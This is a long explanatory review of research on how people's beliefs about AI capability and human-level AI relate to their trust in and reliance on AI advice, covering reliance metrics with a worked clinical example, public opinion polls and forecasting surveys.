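# How beliefs about AI capability affect trust and reliance in medical, financial and legal decisions

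## Trust, reliance and how their calibration is measured

Physicians, lenders, lawyers and judges increasingly get advice from artificial intelligence (AI) but still make the decisions themselves. The software that advises them, called a decision support system, recommends an action, computes a score or raises a warning. Some of these systems do one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan. Others are large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for decades when people follow or reject advice from machines, and whether they do so at the right times. A newer question is how much people's general beliefs about AI affect those choices, especially how close they think it is to human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual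 tasks. Many call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and surveys define it in different ways.

### One recommendation, four separate things

Suppose a physician examines a patient with a swollen leg, thinks a muscle strain is the most likely cause, and is about to send the patient home. The hospital's decision support system, which uses the same notes and blood results, flags a blood clot and recommends an ultrasound scan. She can order the scan or override the recommendation, which means not following it.

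Suppose an AI system flags a possible clot in a patient's swollen leg, and a clinician must decide whether to order a scan. She has two kinds of capability belief, or belief about what AI can do. One is about AI in general, such as that human-level AI is a few years away. The other is about this system and task, such as how many of a hundred swollen legs it will assess correctly. Trust is her attitude that the system will help her reach the right decision, and it matters only because she is unsure and somebody could get hurt. Reliance is what she does. If she orders the scan because of the flag, she has relied on the system, whether or not she felt good about it.

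These four are only loosely linked, so a pollster who knew her view of AI could not reliably predict what she does about the leg.

People's general views about AI don't fully determine how well they expect a particular tool to perform a task. A physician can believe that AI will soon outthink her and still doubt a tool because its developers tested it on patients much younger than hers. Her colleague may think all talk of human-level AI is nonsense but expect the same tool to be right nine times in ten because he has seen last year's audit. Without an audit, people may assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI, an assumption called human projection.

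Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, measured a narrower version of this step. They asked 240 people in the United States to judge from age, education, occupation and working hours whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before starting, participants rated how good they and an AI would be at the task. Then, for each of twelve people, they rated both again and chose whether to decide themselves or hand the case to the AI, without seeing its answer. The prior belief carried over only in part. Among participants who got no extra information, those who had rated the AI ten points higher beforehand rated it about five points higher on individual cases. Among those who saw charts of both the data and the AI's accuracy, the difference was about one point. The prior rating concerned AI on this one task, so the experiment doesn't show how a view on when machines will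 match people affects judgments of individual cases.

In Spitzer and Holstein's study, reliance also depended on how people rated their own ability, which a chain from beliefs about AI to reliance leaves out. By their coefficients, a ten-point rise in the rating of the AI, relative to the participant's general belief, raised the odds of handing over a case by about 12%, while a ten-point fall in the participant's rating of their own ability raised the odds by about 36%. Higher ratings of the AI had no reliable effect on whether the participant and the AI together got the case right, and higher self-ratings were associated with slightly worse results.

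Expected accuracy and trust are harder to separate. In principle, the physician could expect the tool to be right 90% of the time and still distrust it, because its errors occur in patients with fatal clots or because the vendor earns money on every scan. Lay people do not seem to distinguish the two much. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of skin lesions ("XAI" is explainable AI, which shows some grounds for its output). Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had trouble distinguishing the three. We cannot tell from this sample whether dermatologists would do better.

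There is better evidence for the gap between trust and reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best available. A customer may also trust an adviser in general but think a particular piece of advice is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds motives for reliance that have little to do with trust, such as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. For example, a physician at the end of a night shift may order a scan that the software recommends because disputing the recommendation would take longer.

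Few figures are available for the gap between how much people say they rely on AI and how much they actually do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the recommendations. This suggests that questionnaires give some indication of behaviour but are a poor substitute for observing it.

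### Errors in both directions

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability on the task. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. The corresponding behaviours are overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Older writing on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. High trust is therefore not good in itself, since a hospital that raised its physicians' trust in a bad tool would make matters worse.

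Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation, where Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in the 1990s using simulated flight tasks in which an automated aid monitored the instruments for participants. In one experiment, students with no aid did better at the monitoring task than students whose aid was very reliable but not perfect. The errors took two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a system flags a clot that is not there and a physician starts blood thinners despite signs that point elsewhere. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when it does not flag a real clot and the physician does not look for one. Most experiments on AI advice give participants a recommendation every time, so commission errors are easy to count but omission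 errors mostly go unobserved.

Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially among people who have seen the algorithm err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

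Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore named the opposite tendency "algorithm appreciation". In a series of experiments, they found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Professionals who made forecasts for a living were the exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

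The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned away from an algorithm after watching it fail, while Logg's mostly had no failures to look at. Neither tendency is necessarily an error, since a person who prefers the algorithm may be right to do so. These findings suggest that a physician may rely on a tool very differently in her sixth month than in her first. Results from lay participants may also not apply to her at all.

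### Asking people what they think

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy," on a seven-point scale. Ventura and colleagues used the longer Trust in AI Scale, which covers qualities including ability, integrity and transparency. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test separately measures how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs.

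These trust scales are reasonably consistent internally, but they are poorly suited to measuring calibration because they share no unit with the AI's reliability. Nobody can say what error rate a score of 5 out of 7 corresponds to, so a study can show that a warning label lowered trust from 5 to 4, but not whether 4 is too low.

Expected accuracy avoids this problem because the belief and the AI's actual performance are measured in the same unit. The researcher asks a person how many cases in a hundred the AI will get right, then subtracts the number it actually gets right. A positive difference means the person overestimates the AI, and a negative one means they underestimate it. The researcher can also make this comparison case by case if the AI's performance varies between kinds of patient and the researcher knows how it varies.

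Ventura and colleagues compared participants' trust ratings and estimates of the AI's accuracy with its actual performance on the fifteen lesions each participant saw. Of the five introductions to the system they tested, only one reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of single cases. It demonstrated that slight changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Participants were no better calibrated at the end of the fifteen cases than at the start, but they never learned the true diagnoses, so they had no obvious way to improve.

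This measure does not assess how people act on a tool's advice. Someone can score well by knowing exactly how often the tool is right and still follow it in cases where it is wrong.

### Counting what people do

Behavioural measures are based on records of decisions. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It does not show whether the AI influenced a decision, because it also counts cases where a physician would have diagnosed a strain anyway and the AI gave the same diagnosis.

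To measure how much advice influences a decision, researchers use a procedure from older work on human advisers, in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure. It yields a switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the participant changes to the AI's answer.

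When the answer is a number, switching comes in degrees, and the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If the physician first puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the system estimates 60%, and she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the advice fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

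None of these measures depends on whether the advice was any good. Somebody who follows everything scores high on all of them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of measures that look only at disagreements and sort them by who was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases switched to the AI}}{\text{cases where the AI was right and the person was first wrong}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept her answer}}{\text{cases where she was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

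Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on both. The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues defend this partly on ethical grounds, arguing that it matters whether the AI's advice led someone to make a mistake or they would have made it unaided.

### A hundred swollen legs

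Suppose the physician reviews 100 past cases in which a scan later showed whether the patient had a clot. Deciding alone, she is right on 70. The AI is right on 80. Both are right on 56 cases, only the AI on 24, only the physician on 14, and neither on 6. They disagree on the 38 cases where only one of them is right. On the 6 where both are wrong, they gave the same answer, because the only options are clot and no clot.

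She then sees the AI's advice and reconsiders. Of the 24 cases where only the AI was right, she switches to its answer in 12, so her relative AI reliance is 12/24, or 0.5. Of the 14 where only she was right, she keeps her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 7/14, also 0.5. She ends with 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right answers, five more than if she had worked alone and five fewer than if she had followed the AI every time. If she had chosen correctly whenever the two disagreed and one was right, she would have reached 56 + 24 + 14 = 94.

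She rejected good advice 12 times and accepted bad advice 7 times, so she both under-relied and over-relied in the same sitting. An average of the two would hide this, and several of the measures that experimenters report would hide it in a different way. Raees and Papangelis found no agreed standard in the studies they reviewed. The table applies several of the competing formulas to her record.

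| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 81 of 100 final answers match the AI's | 81% |
| Switching rate | 19 of 38 disagreements | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Overreliance, as a share of the AI's wrong answers | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Underreliance, as a share of the AI's right answers | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| Overreliance, as a share of disagreements | 7 of 38 | 18% |
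| Underreliance, as a share of disagreements | 12 of 38 | 32% |

In the last four rows, the same physician's decisions give opposite results depending on the denominator. With the AI's answers in the denominator, her overreliance rate is higher than her underreliance rate (65% to 15%). With disagreements in the denominator, underreliance is higher (32% to 18%). The 65% includes the six cases that she and the AI both got wrong from the start, in which the AI did not change her answer. Any overreliance rate should therefore be reported with its denominator so that it can be compared with others.

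The two 0.5s mean that the physician switched to the AI's advice in half the cases where it was right and half the cases where it was wrong, which is no better than chance on average. Whenever relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 1, the person follows good and bad advice equally often. Only the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 shows any skill in telling them apart.

This is a useful check on published results, including those of Schemmer and colleagues, who had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw which words in the review had driven it. The first group had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%, and Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures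 add up to about 100%. These participants switched in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right, so the 72% mostly reflects a reluctance to switch.

In the group with highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 69%, which sum to 1.08. The explanations may therefore have helped a little, though the rise from 30% to 39% was of borderline statistical significance. Average stated trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.45 out of 7 in the first and 4.40 in the second), so the explanations may have changed what people did without changing how much trust they reported.

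*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the trials were split by whether the AI was right, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall rate.

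### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

People can go wrong by following an AI too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that separates these two errors. They started from a contradiction in the literature. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss in performance came from accepting bad advice, which suggests that the person relied on the AI too much.

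Their reliance level is the probability that the physician takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person under-relies if their level is below the ideal and over-relies if it is above. The physician's level is 19/38 (50%) and the ideal is 24/38 (63%), so this definition gives her a single label, under-reliance.

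The label matters less than the cost, which Guo and colleagues work out in payoffs. Count one point per right answer. The measure then needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it: 80.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker scores: 94.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the physician did, 19 times. She would spend all 19 on the 24 cases where only the AI is right, miss the other 5, and keep her own answer on the 14 where she is right: 89.
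- The physician's actual score is 75.

Reliance loss is the distance from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss the distance from there to the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide each by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 14, which is the most that a combination of person and AI could add to the better of the two alone:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{94 - 89}{14} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{89 - 75}{14} = 1$$

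In plain cases, she lost 5 by following the AI at the wrong rate and 14 by following it on the wrong patients. A campaign to raise her trust would aim to reduce the first loss.

The benchmark of 94, however, assumes that something in each case reveals whether the physician or the AI is right, and there may be no such clue. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person could learn to spot, from random ones, which she could not. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is right more often. For the physician, that means following the AI every time, for a score of 80. She would then have lost 5 cases because of how often she followed the AI and none because of poor discrimination. Her 75 right answers could therefore reflect either poor judgement of individual cases or just too little reliance on the AI, depending on how much she could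 have learned from the notes and blood results. For tasks with rich material, Guo and colleagues address this problem by calculating the benchmark in two ways, one that is bound to be too generous and one that is bound to be too strict, and checking that their conclusions hold under both.

They applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants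 that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, so an experiment like this can show little besides underreliance.

Suppose the physician had expected the AI to be right 95% of the time, when it was right 80% of the time. She would have overestimated it by 15 points, yet she followed it less often than the ideal decision-maker would have. Had she acted on her inflated belief, she would have deferred to the AI in every disagreement and decided 80 cases correctly, five more than she did. A survey that measured only her belief would have classified her as overtrusting the AI and led to the wrong remedy.

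### What the laboratory leaves out

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, and about a third used no real AI, only prepared answers that participants believed came from one. Participants identified birds, solved mazes or guessed incomes. They had no patients or clients, and a wrong answer cost them a few pence. Crowd workers are also new to the task, while a physician has years of practice. This difference bears directly on self-confidence, which accounted for much of what Spitzer and Holstein found.

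Researchers also choose how often the AI errs in these experiments, and their choice can mislead even sensible participants. In the hotel study by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, because they needed enough bad advice to measure how participants responded to it. A participant who guessed the AI's true accuracy and relied on it accordingly would have seemed too trusting.

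The two-step procedure may itself change how people rely on AI. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to commit to their own first. Those who committed first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking for a first answer may therefore help improve reliance, but it complicates measurement because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both need that answer. In daily practice, hardly anyone asks physicians to record an opinion before the AI's flag appears, so researchers who study systems in use need other measures.

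## What people believe about how close AI is to human ability

Most evidence on people's general beliefs about AI comes from opinion polls, nearly all of them American. Pollsters ask whether AI is as intelligent as humans, or will be one day, whether it does better than people at a particular kind of task, and whether respondents trust it. The answers often look contradictory because someone can think a chatbot is smarter than most people and still not believe what it tells them.

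### Is AI as intelligent as a person?

In July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. A third (33%) said better, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse, so 58% thought that AI already thinks at least as well as the average person. Of the polls described here, this one comes closest to measuring how many people believe that human-level AI already exists, though most definitions of human-level AI require more than matching an average person at "thinking".

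YouGov also asked how AI compares with other people, and the answers cast some doubt on what the question measures. The share who rated AI above a toddler exceeded the share who rated it below by 45 points. The margin was 27 points for a high school student, 4 for the average person, and 1 for the average college professor. If respondents had placed AI on a rough scale of ability, its lead should have shrunk by more than three points between the average person and a professor. AI's margin was also larger over Democrats (13 points) and Republicans (15) than over the average person, because members of each party tended to rank AI above the other party. Some of these answers probably express an opinion of those people more than an opinion of AI. But more respondents also rated themselves below AI at thinking than above it.

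People's answers to survey questions about the future of AI can seem to conflict. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports results from a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025. In the poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence." But 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

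Since 61% and 64% of respondents called the first two statements likely, at least 25% must have called both likely. Those two are compatible if AI ends up equal to people and no better. Staying below human intelligence is harder to reconcile with becoming too advanced to control, yet at least 24% called both of those likely. This may be because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them one at a time. The 61% is therefore weak evidence that most Americans expect AI to stop short of human intelligence, and a pollster who had asked only about "any intellectual task" would have reported nearly the opposite.

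Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) avoids some of this by defining its terms. It surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including diagnosing patients and analysing legal cases. They also read about "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental work. They then said when they thought each would be developed, choosing from "Already exists", several ranges of years, and "Never". Very few chose "Never" for either, but respondents disagreed about the dates, and they expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. On a separate question,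 75% expected expert-level AI to arrive and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

The descriptions may have pushed these numbers up, since they told respondents that Google, OpenAI and other companies were already working on such systems. Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or can't yet do. Among those with high scores, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those with low scores. Self-described knowledge was less closely related to expectations. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 71% expected expert-level AI, compared with 78% of those who claimed only a working knowledge. Studies of professionals often ask them how familiar they are with AI, and this result is a reason to test their knowledge as well.

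### Better at some tasks than at others

People's ratings of AI depend heavily on the task. In YouGov's July poll, 44% said AI was better than humans at answering questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. Opinion was nearly even on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and more people rated AI worse than better on creativity (25% better, 37% worse). A physician needs at least the first two abilities, for example to remember which drugs interact and to work out why a patient's leg is swollen. A patient who shares the typical American's views might welcome AI for checking drug interactions but hesitate to rely on it for a diagnosis.

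Respondents who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to rate it above humans on all three kinds of question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026. Among heavy users, 72% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 31% of people who had not used it in the past month. Neither survey can show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who already think well of it use it more.

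YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens from 1 to 5 April, includes a finance question that comes close to a forecast of performance. Asked how they would do at picking stocks compared with an AI chatbot, 35% of respondents thought they would do worse, 16% better and 13% about the same, while 36% were not sure. Respondents compared the chatbot only with themselves, and those who expect it to do better than they would may still expect a financial adviser to outperform it.

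### The public expects slower progress than experts do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. All three groups answered the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes at a given success rate.

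The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. The groups agreed much more closely about the near future. The longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time had taken experts 1.5 hours, and superforecasters expected this to rise to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, experts to 3.4 and the public to 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two.

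Taken together, the public's two forecasts suggest that people expect AI progress to slow down sharply and soon. They expect AI's record to double from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months, but then to take roughly another decade to reach 8 hours, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The forecasts are medians of separate questions, so perhaps few individuals held exactly this pair of views.

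The pattern extended beyond software. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises 68 forecasts from the same panel. On questions about capability, the public agreed with the experts 9% of the time. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

Experts can be wrong too, and they were probably too cautious in the one short-term forecast above. If so, the public is probably further off about the pace of progress. But someone who expects too little of AI in 2037 could still be too quick to believe what a chatbot says today.

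### Why nobody can mark the public's answers

Whether people overestimate AI depends on how capable it is, which in late 2026 varies enormously by task. Mathematics has seen some of the fastest progress. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* traces results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Specialised systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI working in ordinary language scored 35, enough for gold. In 2026 several models reportedly got full marks, though the Olympiad's coordinators did not certify those scores. An OpenAI model also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians checked and wrote up the result.

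In September, OpenAI published what it said was a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said of the human role in his field, "I don't want to say it's all over," but he also would not say that it isn't over.

Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether AI beats humans at complex reasoning, depending on whether they knew about these results or had just seen an office chatbot misread a simple contract. An AI's ability to prove a geometry theorem is also weak evidence of whether a hospital's software will recognise a blood clot. METR's figure of about three hours, from May, applies to one model on software tasks at an 80% success rate.

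Nor do the surveys agree on what AI would have to match.

| Survey | What AI has to match | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2026 | The average person, at thinking, now | 58% say AI is better or about the same |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025, in Android Central | Humans, at any intellectual task, at some time | 64% think it likely |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Skilled experts, across a wide range of tasks | 75% expect it to arrive |
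| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A professional better than 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median expert puts the chance before 2100 at 80%, and the date, if it happens, at 2050 |

An AI could pass the first of these tests years before it passed the last, so people who disagree about whether human-level AI is near may disagree about the facts, or they may only mean different things by the term. The last test also measures agreement, because the institute asked for the chance that more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system existed. The typical expert was very unsure of the date. If such a system does arrive, the median forecast gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

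### High ratings and low trust

The polls are more consistent on trust. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21% said almost all of the time (3%) or most of the time (18%), while 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. These figures had barely changed since April 2025, although the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. At least 30% of US adults have therefore used AI for research without thinking they can trust it most of the time.

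Quinnipiac's 21% and YouGov's 58% come from different people surveyed in different months. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked the same people about both ability and trustworthiness. They surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. While 48.8% agreed at least somewhat that it is capable of producing reliable content, only 22.3% agreed that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. So at least 26% agreed with the first statement but not the second. Only 20.2% thought generative AI could tell right from wrong.

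These views are compatible. "Better than humans" compares AI with people, while trust depends more on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. An AI that answered 70% of hard factual questions correctly would do better than nearly everyone and still get 30% wrong. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4% knew that even a definitive answer might be wrong.

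Distrust of the companies behind AI probably adds to this. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll under the same title, released on 30 September, found that only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a fear that makes little sense unless they think AI will become very capable. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Some people may therefore trust AI less because they think it is more capable.

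In its March poll, Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they would rather rely on AI, a human or both to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 81% chose both, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. It may be, but a person who trusted the AI completely might still choose both, believing that two readers catch more than one. Quinnipiac did not specify how accurate the pair would be, and adding a human can make the results worse, as in the example of the hundred swollen legs.

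People are also more cautious about medical and legal advice than about financial advice. YouGov's April poll asked what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do:

| Use | Should be allowed | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Give medical information short of that | 27% | 54% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

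In the same poll, 30% said they had asked AI for health advice, slightly more than the share who thought AI should be allowed to give medical information. Some respondents may have answered the question about what AI should be allowed to do with other people's safety in mind. Views on what the law should permit are a rough guide to how much people trust AI, and a worse guide to what they do when they are ill.

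### What professionals believe

Professional bodies tend to ask their members about their use of AI and attitudes toward it, which doesn't show how close to human ability the members think it is. In a survey by the American Medical Association in late 2024, about two-thirds of physicians said they used some form of AI in their work, and 35% were more enthusiastic than concerned about it. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, about 30% of lawyers said their offices used AI. Both surveys are now old, and their results can't be compared with YouGov's 58%. It is unknown how far physicians, lawyers and finance professionals differ from the public in their beliefs about how close AI is to human ability.

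Stanford HAI reports a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work. In most North American and European countries, the figure was between 40% and 48%. Those lower figures are about twice Quinnipiac's 21%, but the questions differ, and employees may have been thinking of one familiar tool they use for routine tasks.

The same report includes a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of AI specialists, defined as people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of these specialists, 84% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of US adults. For criminal justice, the figures were 32% and 19%. The specialists' views can't substitute for those of clinicians or judges, because they know how AI systems are built but most have not done either job.

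Mathematicians offer a better hint of what happens when AI reaches the level of a profession's own work. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on conversations with more than 20 of them at their world congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly surpass professional mathematicians at their current work. Many others were optimistic, and a fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent. The reporter spoke to whoever was there, so the conversations can't show how common each view is. But the mathematicians disagreed even though they all knew the field and had heard about the same results. Physicians or lawyers may be just as divided, in which case an average for the profession would be a poor guide to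 what any one of them believes.

### From an opinion to a decision at work

None of these polls gave respondents a case to decide or advice to follow, so none measured reliance. Respondents also answered mainly as citizens, patients and customers. In Quinnipiac's question about scans, 81% wanted to keep a human involved, and that human would be a radiologist. If a radiologist were asked the same question, her answer might reflect her liability or job prospects as much as her opinion of the software. At work, the hospital's rules and the length of the queue also affect whether she follows the software's advice.

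People's opinions about AI also change within a few months. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026 what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. The share expecting a negative effect hardly changed, from 42% to 39%, but individual answers changed more. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, so the spring answers accounted for about 41% of the variation in the summer ones. If a researcher surveyed physicians in spring and studied their decisions in summer, some of the physicians would have changed their beliefs in between.

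Only an experiment can establish whether rating AI as more intelligent makes people take more of its advice. But a survey could improve on the ones above by, for example, asking radiologists to estimate how accurate their software is and checking their estimates against an audit.

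## Experiments that measure or change beliefs about machine intelligence

Testing whether people who think AI is intelligent take more of its advice requires measuring both in the same people. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) did this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, using a quiz about the populations of countries with 410 US adults. Other researchers have tried to change what people believe, for example by showing them videos about LLMs or telling them that an AI was helping when none was. In these experiments, people who rate AI as more intelligent tend to rely on it more, but the evidence that their opinion causes the reliance is much weaker.

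### A quiz with advice from "ChatGPT"

Participants each answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could keep their own answer or change it. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten of these ratings, including those for reasoning, memory and knowing, measured intelligence. The other ten, including those for fear, pleasure and guilt, measured "experience", the capacity to feel things. In a separate question, participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness, though 43% of participants gave consciousness the lowest possible score.

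Colombatto and colleagues presented the advice as ChatGPT's but took it from people who had done the quiz earlier, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When the advice conflicted with a participant's answer, which happened on 39% of the questions, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%.

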